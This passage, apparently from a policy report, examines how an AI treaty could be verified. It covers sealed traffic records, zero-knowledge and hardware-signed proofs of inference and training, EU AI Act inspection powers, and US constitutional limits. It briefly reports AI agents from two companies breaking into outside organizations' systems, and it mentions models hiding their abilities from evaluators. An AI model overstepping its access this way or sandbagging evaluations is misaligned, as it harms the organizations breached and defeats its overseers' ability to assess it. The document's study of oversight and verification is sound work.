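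A cheating operator might instead invent a training history that passes this test, or join pieces of different runs and present them as one. The join affects only a single point in the history, so a random sample would probably miss it. Inspectors would need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. They could also require the operator to use the training data in a random order, which makes it harder to construct a sequence that leads to weights chosen in advance. But this requirement doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data as it trains. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a forgery that passes all the known tests.

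Operators could also exaggerate how much computing a genuine job took. For example, an operator could declare the same job twice and spend the hours declared for the second run on something forbidden. If inspectors reran part of the job, they would get the right result for both declarations, so they would also have to look for duplicates and padding.

### How much evidence an agreement needs

Cankaya expects that aggregate figures, such as the size of a training run or the share of computing spent on training, won't be enough to catch secret AI development or use. The sample rules in Cankaya's draft include a list of approved models, a list of forbidden uses, and a requirement that advanced models reason in text that people can follow. A total count of operations is almost useless for checking compliance with any of these. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each pass through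 a model, but asks readers whether this is too ambitious.

Scher and Thiergart put more weight on methods that inspectors could use soon. They argue that most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of development, and that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. They include rerunning parts of a workload as an option, but call the mutually trusted computers it requires "a tall order." They mainly consider rules about where chips are, how large training runs may be, and whether a test of a model is genuine.

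Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules being verified. A complete record of network traffic would add almost nothing to inspections and counts for verifying a cap on chips, and it would expose far more information. Cankaya's argument is stronger for rules on approved models and banned uses, because chip counts, link speeds and power readings don't identify the exact model or what a customer asked it to do.

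A cap on the size of training runs may require more than simple methods. Simple methods are enough if the declared chips could not reach the cap even at full speed. They may also be enough if slow links keep the chips from training together. However, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that simple bandwidth limits may hardly slow training and that existing prototypes of stronger checks fall short. Its author later judged that better prototypes could be ready soon.

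Under a tight cap, detailed records could reduce what the operator has to disclose. In the earlier example, an operator had to show that its utilization was below 64 percent, but the inspector could not check this from the job log. The sealed computers could repeat a few training steps, count the operations per step, multiply by the total number of steps, and report only whether the result was under the cap. The inspector would learn less about the operator's engineering than from a utilization figure, provided the records covered the whole run.

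Traffic can't be recorded after the fact, so installing taps before they are needed would also preserve records that inspectors could later examine with better software. If a treaty began with chip counts and added rules on models later, inspectors without these records would have no evidence about which models had run in the meantime.

### What the inspector could still learn

The system creates a large store of sensitive data that might not otherwise exist. The operator has to keep customers' requests and the replies for as long as the inspector may ask about them, whereas some AI companies now let customers opt out of having any data kept. Baker and colleagues suggest exempting small customers, letting large ones keep their own records, or deleting everything after a few days. The inspector could also choose a random sample of fingerprints early, so that the operator had to keep only the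 matching records. Early deletion would protect customers best, but it would prevent inspectors from rechecking old records when someone discovers a new way to cheat.

Fingerprints can also leak information if they cover too little text. An inspector can't reverse a fingerprint, but can compute the fingerprints of likely messages and look for a match. If a fingerprint covered a single token, there would be only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip, as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin, could guess any plausible sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend that each fingerprint cover at least ten tokens, or 100 packets.

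That calculation assumes about 1,000 plausible choices for each token. A standard letter in which only the diagnosis changes has far fewer plausible versions, however long it is, so medical or legal forms may need more protection. Timestamps and other unpredictable details in the record would make guessing harder. The number of fingerprints per hour could also show how busy the data center is, which a rival might use to estimate how well a new product is selling.

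The agreed answer also carries information. As with a monitor that only raises an alarm, yes-or-no answers are far too slow to leak a model's weights, but about 30 could describe its architecture, which is 1 percent of a day's output at 3,000 answers a day. The inspector's machine couldn't send such a description by giving false answers, because they wouldn't match the other machines' answers. But all the machines run the same screening program, and its questions could be designed to extract a secret.

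Reasonable questions can together reveal sensitive information. If the inspector may ask whether utilization is below 64 percent, then whether it is below 32, and so on, seven answers are enough to determine it to within one percentage point. The agreement would therefore have to fix the thresholds as well as the form of the answer. It could also limit the answers to one verdict a day for all the challenges together, which reduces 3,000 answers to one.

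An operator would want to read the screening program before it runs, but then the inspector could not use the secret tests that Baker and colleagues propose. To allow secret tests, the operator would have to accept a program it hasn't read and rely on the program's limited output to protect its proprietary information.

### When a fault looks like cheating

Cankaya distinguishes three ways a challenge can fail. If the record is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint, the operator has failed outright. If the record matches but running the work again gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the model, or someone may have recorded the wrong software version. If the sealed computers' outputs don't match one another, the computers release nothing, and the two sides have to find out why.

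The first rule would penalize honest operators for drive failures. If 1 percent of the 45,000 drives in the storage estimate failed in a year, the operator would lose the records on 450 drives and fail any challenge that concerned them. To avoid this, it would need a second copy of everything, which would roughly double the cost of storage. Errors in re-running would also be frequent. With 3,000 challenges a day, a false mismatch rate of one in 10,000 would lead to about two investigations a week.

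An investigation may reveal some of the information that the system was meant to keep secret. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and then checking more samples from the suspicious area. If doubts remain, the sealed computers could release more information, and more and more people could read the records, beginning with the operator's own employees. As a last resort, inspectors would read the code themselves. Inspectors could also demand that the chips be switched off during the investigation.

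A dishonest inspector might therefore cause faults on purpose to gain more access. Each deliberate fault could also convey one bit, since the inspector's machine could block an answer or let it through. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a normal rate of faults and investigate if faults exceed it. They would need months of testing with honest operators to establish that rate, and the draft leaves open how investigators should tell error from malice.

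### What exists so far

| Part of the system | What people have built | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial devices; Germany's stock exchange uses 60 in Frankfurt to record trading traffic | A product that only computes fingerprints, without software; proof that taps work on the fastest AI links |
| Removing hidden messages from headers and timing | A research prototype based on a programmable network switch | A version with fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram |
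| The complete gateway | A software simulation that handles 39 megabits a second | Working hardware, and attacks on it by security experts |
| Exact re-running | An emulator that reproduces the arithmetic of a model with four billion weights | A faster version, and tests at the scale of leading models |
| Sealed computers | Simpler boxes for warhead inspections that release only a yes or no | The three-way system for AI, including safe ways to install it and supply it with power and programs |
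| Screening for forbidden uses | Content filters; a demonstration in which a language model told training from inference using telemetry | Software that a determined state can't mislead |

The first column comes from the two 2026 designs. Cankaya and colleagues describe the gateway as "conceptual for now." The simulated gateway would have to run about 2,500 times faster to keep up with a single 100-gigabit link, although other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a realistic first test would need only one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the records.

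## Proving facts about a computation without showing it

In Cankaya's design, sealed computers supplied by the inspector rerun a sample of the operator's work, so they handle the model and the customer's text. Cryptographers and chip makers offer ways to avoid that. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator does an extra calculation on its own machines and gives the inspector a file to check. With confidential computing, a chip isolates a job from the people who run the machine and signs a report of what the chip loaded. Either method could certify that an answer came from an approved model without revealing the weights.

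### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes what this means for a language model. An honest operator can always produce a proof that the inspector accepts, while a dishonest one has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. The inspector learns nothing about the weights beyond the statement itself. Checking the proof must also take much less work than the original computation, because otherwise the inspector would need a data center as well.

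Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) by lists of numbers. Suppose a tiny model has one secret matrix of four weights, with 3 and 5 in the first row and 2 and 7 in the second. The input is (4, 6), so the output is:

(3 × 4 + 5 × 6, 2 × 4 + 7 × 6) = (42, 50)

The inspector knows the input and output and holds a commitment to the weights. Both sides do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

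1. The operator fills a second matrix, the mask, with random numbers from 0 to 100: 60 and 17 in the first row, 88 and 45 in the second. It sends a commitment to the mask, along with the mask multiplied by the input, which is (39, 16).
2. The inspector picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 9.
3. The operator multiplies each weight by 9, adds the mask and sends the result: 87 and 62 in the first row, 5 and 7 in the second.
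4. The inspector multiplies this masked matrix by the input and gets (13, 62). If the operator is honest, 39 + 9 × 42 and 16 + 9 × 50 should leave the same remainders, and they do.

The inspector must also confirm that the masked matrix contains the committed weights. Some commitments allow this because they can be combined: from the commitments to the weights and the mask, anyone can calculate the commitment to "mask plus 9 times the weights." (An ordinary hash doesn't have this property.)

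The masked matrix reveals nothing about the weights, because the mask could have been anything. The random starting counts in the warhead detectors hid the measurements in the same way. If the operator had claimed 43 instead of 42, it could have passed only by guessing the inspector's number in advance, which had a 1 in 101 chance of working. Real systems use much larger numbers.

The output reveals some information about the weights, because its two results give the inspector two equations in four unknowns. The results from a second, suitably different input would let the inspector solve for all four. In a real model, the operator therefore also commits to the results of every layer instead of revealing them.

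This simple version would also require a masked copy of all the weights, about two terabytes for a large model. Practical systems use sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about a single random point through a series of random questions. For steps that aren't multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, the operator proves that it took the right values from an agreed table. A hash function can replace the inspector's random choices, so the operator can write the whole proof alone.

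### Proving where an answer came from

Until recently, such proofs took far too long for large models. In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reported that the fastest known system took 15 minutes for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights.

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic and researchers from several other institutions published FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

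*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Before the first proof, the operator spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary service, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

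FlashProve's proofs cover less than these figures might suggest. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that by default a proof checks only one token, the most likely next word after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check those choices. It also accepts a reply that the operator has cut short. (Solberg developed a competing system, but these are specific claims that others can test, since the code is public.)

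The software could also contain mistakes. The team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. Every token follows from the prompt, the weights and a random seed that the operator did not choose, so the operator cannot hide data in the choice of words. On a single chip, Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens and cost about 6.4 cents.

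However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that an outsider could recover them after about 20,000 proofs. An inspector who requested 3,000 a day would have enough within a week. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

#### The proof is about a copy

FlashProve and Sable both prove facts about an integer version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic doesn't always round the same way. The integer version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3 percent of the time in Sable and about 91 to 93 percent in FlashProve. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, Sable's integer versions of two newer models scored within two points of the originals.

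A proof therefore applies to an answer only if the operator actually served it from the integer version. If only approved models may run, the regulator would have to test and approve that version, and the operator would have to change how it serves customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving ordinary inference, with an agreed allowance for rounding in each operation. That would be much easier for operators to adopt, but any allowance for rounding may also give a dishonest operator some room to cheat.

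FlashProve is designed for a customer who already has the prompt and the reply. An inspector checking a bank's conversation shouldn't see either, so a treaty would need a version that also hides the text behind a cryptographic commitment.

### Proving how a model was trained

Training is much harder to prove, because the proof must cover the backward pass and the weight updates as well as the forward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. At that rate, proving one Llama 3.1 training step, which took about 6.2 seconds, would occupy the same chips for about 36 days.

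Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving what a finished model can do. The operator first commits to the weights. The inspector then chooses test questions, and the operator proves the committed model's score on them. Because the weights are fixed before the questions arrive, the operator can't train the model to pass. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and the proof took less than half a second to check. The researchers timed these operations separately, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

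This method could help enforce a rule that requires safety tests. The inspector would learn the score but not the weights. The operator would see the questions, though, so the inspector would need new ones each time. The score also doesn't indicate how much computing the training used, so the method doesn't help enforce a cap on training runs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only samples of the training itself. Before the run, the operator commits to its training data, starting weights and a private description of its method. During the run, the chips take fingerprints of intermediate results, and network taps take fingerprints of the traffic between servers. Without the taps, an operator could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place. The inspector later picks a step at random. The operator repeats that step on its own chips and proves, for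 a random sample of the arithmetic, that the results fit the fingerprints. The proof applies directly to the arithmetic the chips use, so no integer copy of the computation is needed.

The scheme would add an estimated 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a run like Llama 3.1's, mostly because the chips must calculate everything in a fixed order so that the operator can repeat the calculations exactly. That estimate excludes the cost of making the proofs. Splitting single layers among several chips, which is common in large runs, would cost more until someone writes new software for it.

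Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept would take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, models that use only some of their weights at a time, or runs spread over several data centers. Many leading models use at least one of these, so the word "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast about simpler training runs than most developers would now choose.

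### Chips that sign a report

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that keeps a job's code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 was an early AI chip with this feature. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature, and it can use its key to sign a report of what it loaded. An inspector who trusts the key can use the report to confirm that an approved program ran, without seeing its data.

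In principle, such reports could cover most of what a treaty requires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a feasibility review from April 2026, gives the examples of a safety test that ran and produced a certain result, a forbidden dataset that stayed out of the training, and a total amount of computing below a threshold. But the review finds that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed:

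| Method | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Ready now | Needs a lot of staff and can't be continuous |
| Signed reports secure enough for a treaty | Needs research and development | Protection didn't yet extend to jobs on several AI chips; power and timing can leak secrets |
| Counters on the chip that add up its operations | Needs research and development | Existing counters are for finding faults, and the chip's own software can reach them |
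| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research and development | No protocol that is both efficient and provably secure |
| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Speculative | No prototype |

A reliable counter would be especially useful for a cap on training runs, because it would count operations directly, so the operator wouldn't have to disclose its utilization. The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take four more years to reach data centers.

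Protected modes also have a poor security record. Researchers have repeatedly broken the one Intel built into its ordinary processors, for instance by manipulating the chip's voltage. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a post on the company blog noze, notes that Nvidia's guarantee for the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. That gap may be acceptable to a bank renting chips from a reputable cloud company, but in an arms control inspection the operator owns the building, may have help from a state's laboratories and can work on a chip for months.

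#### Whose signature counts

Even a chip that nobody could break would leave a political problem. If an American operator presents reports signed with Nvidia's keys, China has to trust that the American government hasn't obtained a key and forged them. A Chinese operator using the same chips has to worry that they contain a hidden way to leak its work. With Huawei chips, the American side would have the same two worries about China.

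*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses several remedies. Rival states could publicly review an existing design, with a reason given for every choice, since unexplained choices might conceal a weakness. Some people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards. States that still didn't trust the design after the review could design a new security chip together.

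A device could also apply the principle of Cankaya's sealed computers by carrying two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking if their outputs differ. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting it inside several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. They suppose that the security measures might then cost 10 percent of the price of the AI chip instead of 5 percent, which would be affordable. Time is the greater difficulty, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom chips secure enough for verification to take six to ten years.

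A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dispute because the inspector can check it on any computer and doesn't have to trust the chip that produced it.

### Auditing blocks of a computation

Protected hardware is more practical if it only has to check small parts of a job. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model (train it further) on their data. The customer wants to know that the company did the work as agreed, but the company doesn't want to reveal the weights.

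AFTUNE divides training into a grid of blocks, each covering, for example, four model layers and eight training steps. The company stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends fingerprints of them to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks. A protected processor at the company checks the stored numbers against the fingerprints, recomputes those blocks and reports whether the results match. Since one block's output is the next block's input, the company can't falsify a block without creating a mismatch somewhere.

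AFTUNE lets the training run on ordinary AI chips. It added 11 to 28 percent to the training time for a model with 14 billion weights, whereas running all the training inside a protected processor took about 31 times as long as normal, even for a small image model. Checking a block took between 30 seconds and two minutes, depending on its size, plus up to 40 seconds to prepare the data. Storage may be a bigger burden, since AFTUNE produced at least 179 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples. A million examples would need about 87 terabytes.

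If the company falsified a tenth of 1,000 blocks, checking ten at random would find at least one of them 65 percent of the time. But if it falsified only one block, ten checks would find it 1 percent of the time. Customers can improve their odds by choosing what to check. Poisoned training data, for instance, has to enter through the first layers, so they can check those.

AFTUNE can audit inference in the same way, but when the model used a common 16-bit number format, rounding made honest results differ so much that a cheat could stay within the allowed error. The check was reliable with 32-bit numbers, but these take twice as much memory, and operators seldom use them to serve large models.

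AFTUNE's customer supplies the training data and chooses the settings, so the company has no need to hide them. If an inspector took the customer's place, the developer would want to keep both secret, and would probably also object to the inspector choosing blocks by layer, since that requires knowing how many layers there are. Jin and colleagues also assume that nobody breaks into the protected processor. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead has a committee rerun samples on ordinary chips, which adds 14.3 percent to the computing, but it doesn't keep the data private in a dispute.

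### What a valid certificate leaves open

In Baker and colleagues' terms, a proof can establish that a declared job happened (1A) and, if the rule can be written as a program, that the job obeyed it (1B). It gives no evidence that the chips did nothing else (2A) or that there are no secret chips (2B). It also doesn't show where the job ran, so an operator could produce valid proofs on a few chips in another building while using the inspected hall to train a forbidden model.

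Signed reports work somewhat better, because each one comes from a particular chip. Inspectors could require regular reports from every chip they had counted and ask about any gaps. This would work only if the reports covered everything each chip did, and it would still miss undeclared chips. Both methods therefore depend on chip counts, network taps or power readings to account for any other computing in the hall.

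The two sides must also agree on exactly what the operator has to prove, and the wording of that statement can reveal secrets. Liang and colleagues assume that the inspector knows the model's architecture, which is often secret. Song's design hides more but still fixes some of the model's rough dimensions in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the description of the training private, so the inspector would learn only that the run followed some fixed method and met the agreed conditions. Someone then has to check that the conditions mean the same thing for every possible method.

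Rules about content are harder to specify. To prove that a model's training data contained no virology papers, the two sides would need a program that recognizes such papers. If they used the developer's own filter, the inspectors would learn part of the developer's method for preparing data. If the inspectors wrote the filter, the developer could study it and find papers it misses. The same problem arises in proving that a hidden conversation contained no forbidden request.

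### What an operator could prove today

An operator can't practically prove every answer, because at 72 times the computation of ordinary service, a hall with 10,000 chips would need another 720,000. Inspectors could instead ask for proofs of a random sample. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove a daily sample of 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours. As with the sealed traffic records, a sample of that size could rule out a rate of false answers above one in 1,000, if each proof were certain to expose a false answer.

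FlashProve's default setting checks only one token of a reply, so a proof may well miss a false answer. Suppose an operator secretly serves an altered model that picks the same next token as the approved one 90 percent of the time. The check would then catch only a tenth of the false answers, and the 3,000 proofs would rule out only a violation affecting more than about 1 percent of answers. Inspectors should therefore insist on the setting that checks the whole reply, although its looser standard may let some substitutions through.

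Under those conditions, operators can already prove which model produced a sample of short answers, at least for models with up to 400 billion weights. It is less certain that they can do this for long documents. Sable took about 4.3 times as long for 16,384 tokens as for 4,096, so proving time rises slightly faster than length, and FlashProve's published results stop at 1,024 tokens.

The largest training job anyone has audited with these methods at a tolerable overhead is fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights, and that result depends on trusting the maker of the protected processor. No one can yet prove how much computing went into a large pre-training run, which is what inspectors would most need to know under a cap on training compute.

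## European and American law on access to weights, code and customer data

When the European Union enforces its AI law, it protects developers' secrets through legal rather than technical means. Its officials can inspect a developer's code and weights directly, but may not pass on what they learn. In the United States, the harder legal question is whether the government may look at customers' data at all.

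### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request changes. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as escalating in sequence.

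Evaluation is the closest of the three to an inspection. The official text of *Article 92*, on the European Commission's website, allows an evaluation when documents from the developer aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or when the office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The office must first consult a board of member states. A request for access to the model must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

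Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10. Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may ask for access to:

- the source code and weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the system's internal state, which evaluators may inspect and change while they use the model;
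- anything the developer's own employees can reach.

An AI developer has to make sure that no technical or other restriction materially impedes the evaluation, whereas a chemical plant may cover its computers before inspectors arrive.

The main limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation." If officials want to know whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, they can ask it, so they would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights. They would have a better case if they suspected the model was hiding some of its abilities. A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but can't decide for itself what to withhold.

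The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This helps prevent the developer from reading the test questions and training its model to pass, but it also removes the developer's best record of what the evaluators opened or copied. In Cankaya's design for sealed traffic records, the operator receives a copy of everything the inspector receives, so that it can detect a leak. Developers may not have that protection under the European rule.

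The Commission can demand this only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer could therefore argue for hiding what the evaluators typed while still recording how much data left its systems.

### Binding the people who see the secrets

Because the developer can conceal little, its protection depends on rules for the people who inspect its information. The AI Act's general secrecy rule, *Article 78* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), requires the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary," and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

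The regulation adds duties for outside experts and for anyone who reads the file in a case that may end in a fine:

| Who | What they may see | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Commission officials | Whatever the evaluation requires | Article 78; the duty of professional secrecy in the EU's founding treaties, which continues after they leave |
| Outside experts who evaluate the model | The same, within their assignment | The same secrecy duties; checks on their independence and security; dismissal |
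| Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for an accused developer | Nearly the whole file, including other companies' secrets | The Commission knows their names in advance; they may not show the secrets to their client |
| The accused developer's own staff | The documents cited against it | The Commission removes other companies' secrets first |

Before appointing an outside expert, the European Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with an AI company, or has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto. If the expert fails to keep the information secure, the Commission may end the appointment.

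Expert evaluators may have seen a developer's weights, but the regulation sets no waiting period before they can take a job with a rival and relies instead on the general secrecy duty. It has stricter rules for an accused developer's outside advisers. If they join that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must report the move and give assurances that they no longer have access to the secret documents.

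The rules on access to the Commission's files protect companies' confidential information from their rivals. Suppose the Commission's evidence for fining a developer includes a rival's test results. The developer has a right to answer that evidence, but its engineers could learn from the rival's methods. Its outside advisers can therefore read the full results and argue about them without telling the engineers what they contain. The Commission decides whether the advisers read the documents electronically or at its offices. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document even from the advisers.

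The Commission may require the rival to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version with the secrets blacked out, and briefly describe what is behind each redaction. If the rival doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. A chemical plant must similarly show by other means that whatever it covers is irrelevant.

Some critics thought the AI Act protected secrets too strongly. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that the design of Article 78 led to disclosure failures, and proposed giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The 2026 regulation moves partly in that direction by specifying what access can include.

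The AI Act treats some government secrets more cautiously than company secrets. When police, immigration or asylum authorities develop certain high-risk AI systems themselves, the technical documentation stays on their premises, and only officials with the right security clearance may read it or a copy. The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. An AI treaty might have to cover them, and its inspectors could not count on the same access to them that the Commission has to a private company.

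### Whether the Commission has used its powers

The Commission has demanded documents, but there is no public sign that it has demanded access to a model. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks received extra questions.

The European Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies broke into outside organizations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter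 #115*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

Under Article 92, the European Commission should generally try documents first when it is checking compliance, so four months without an evaluation isn't strong evidence that it is reluctant. The Commission has also called technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice." Uuk describes an open letter from three civil society groups and several supporters that urged the EU to go on to evaluations and to build the capacity to verify what developers say about their computing. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety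 teams inside leading developers. Martino Lena agrees that access is necessary, but warns that developers still largely decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing.

The Commission's powers may also be too narrow for a treaty. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could examine a model on the market but perhaps not one still in training. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training runs would need access well before a model goes on the market.

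### Customers' data and the US Constitution

The computers that host a model may also hold customers' files. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches, may protect those files from inspectors. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines what would happen if the government made cloud companies report on their customers' AI work.

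Suppose a hospital rents chips to train a model on patient records. It encrypts the records and keeps the key, and the chips process them in a protected mode, so the cloud company can't read them. A new law then orders the company to find out what its customers are training and to tell inspectors. Lu's argument that this could be an unconstitutional search has three steps:

1. **The company would be acting for the government.** The amendment doesn't restrict private companies unless they search on the government's behalf. One appeals court found that Google was not a government agent when it detected images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report images it knew about but not to look for them. The hospital's cloud company would be looking only because the new law told it to.
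2. **The hospital could reasonably expect privacy.** Encrypting a file resembles locking a briefcase. The Supreme Court has also given strong protection to the contents of phones and to records of where phones have been, partly because they reveal so much.
3. **Using a cloud company doesn't give up that privacy.** People usually lose protection for information they voluntarily give a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. That probably covers the hospital's name, payments and chip-hours, which the cloud company needs for its own purposes. Lu argues that it doesn't cover encrypted contents.

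It therefore matters how much a law requires the company to do. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. Lu thinks this would not have made the companies government agents, because they would have had to report only what they knew. But they might have found it hard to judge a model's potential without examining the customer's data. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

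In 2001, the legal scholar Orin Kerr made the most direct objection to the second step. He argued that encrypting a message is like writing it in code or a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never barred the government from working out what such a message means. On this view, decrypting the hospital's files would not be a search if inspectors already had them lawfully. Kerr's critics treat an encryption key as a lock, because a reader can translate a language or work out a simple code but can't guess a modern key.

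Lu thinks more recent Supreme Court decisions favor the critics, although courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud. Kerr's objection also seems weaker here than in a case about an intercepted message, because the inspectors would not already have the files and might have to make the company defeat its own protections to get them.

Consent is a more practical way around the Fourth Amendment, since a cloud company could write inspections into its contracts. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent. One found that a Microsoft customer had agreed to scans by accepting the terms of service. Another held that an internet company's right to read its customers' email did not end their expectation of privacy. A third accepted consent where the terms clearly warned that the company would help law enforcement. Lu finds no such warning in the terms of Amazon,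 Microsoft or Google, but a treaty could lead Congress to require one. A court might then question whether customers had really consented if every cloud company had to offer the same terms.

Inspections of regulated industries, which Lu doesn't discuss, could give the government another argument. The Supreme Court allows some warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and firearms sales, partly because business owners in those trades know to expect them. Congress could try to treat AI data centers the same way. But the Court has kept the list short, and the exception might not cover customers outside the data center business, such as a hospital that rents chips.

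Requiring a company to build a way into its encrypted service raises a separate free speech problem under the First Amendment. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and Lu argues that the government would be forcing the company to write code that contradicts its promises to customers. Apple argued similarly in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to get into a locked iPhone, but the FBI got in another way before the courts resolved the issue. Opponents answer that code that merely performs a function isn't speech. A requirement to report plain facts, such as the length of a training run, would probably be lawful.

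Inspectors enforcing a treaty's cap on chips or training runs could probably collect chip counts and chip-hours without a constitutional challenge, because these are usage figures. Treaty rules on approved models and banned uses are more open to challenge because they concern contents.

It is unclear whether a sealed computer that reads a customer's text but reports only yes or no is conducting a search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that testing a powder only to find out whether it was cocaine was not a search, because the result could reveal no other private fact. A similar argument might support a narrow check for forbidden AI uses. However, the agents in that case already had the powder lawfully, whereas the sealed computer would first have to obtain the customer's text.

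### Secrecy duties between rival states

The European method depends on the Commission's power over both the developer and the evaluators. Developers want to sell in the EU, and evaluators risk their appointments and reputations if they leak. A treaty inspector from a rival state, however, may report to a government that wants the secret. That government would have no reason to prosecute the inspector for leaking it, and might reward them.

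Leaks of training methods would also be hard to trace. If a Chinese developer abandoned an approach that had failed at an American one, nobody could easily tell whether it had received a tip or found the problem on its own. Switching off the logs would make an investigation even harder.

Governments can have trouble arranging access even when they are close allies and the access is voluntary. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. Anthropic then limited the institute's access to one model, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), before the administration reversed its position in October.

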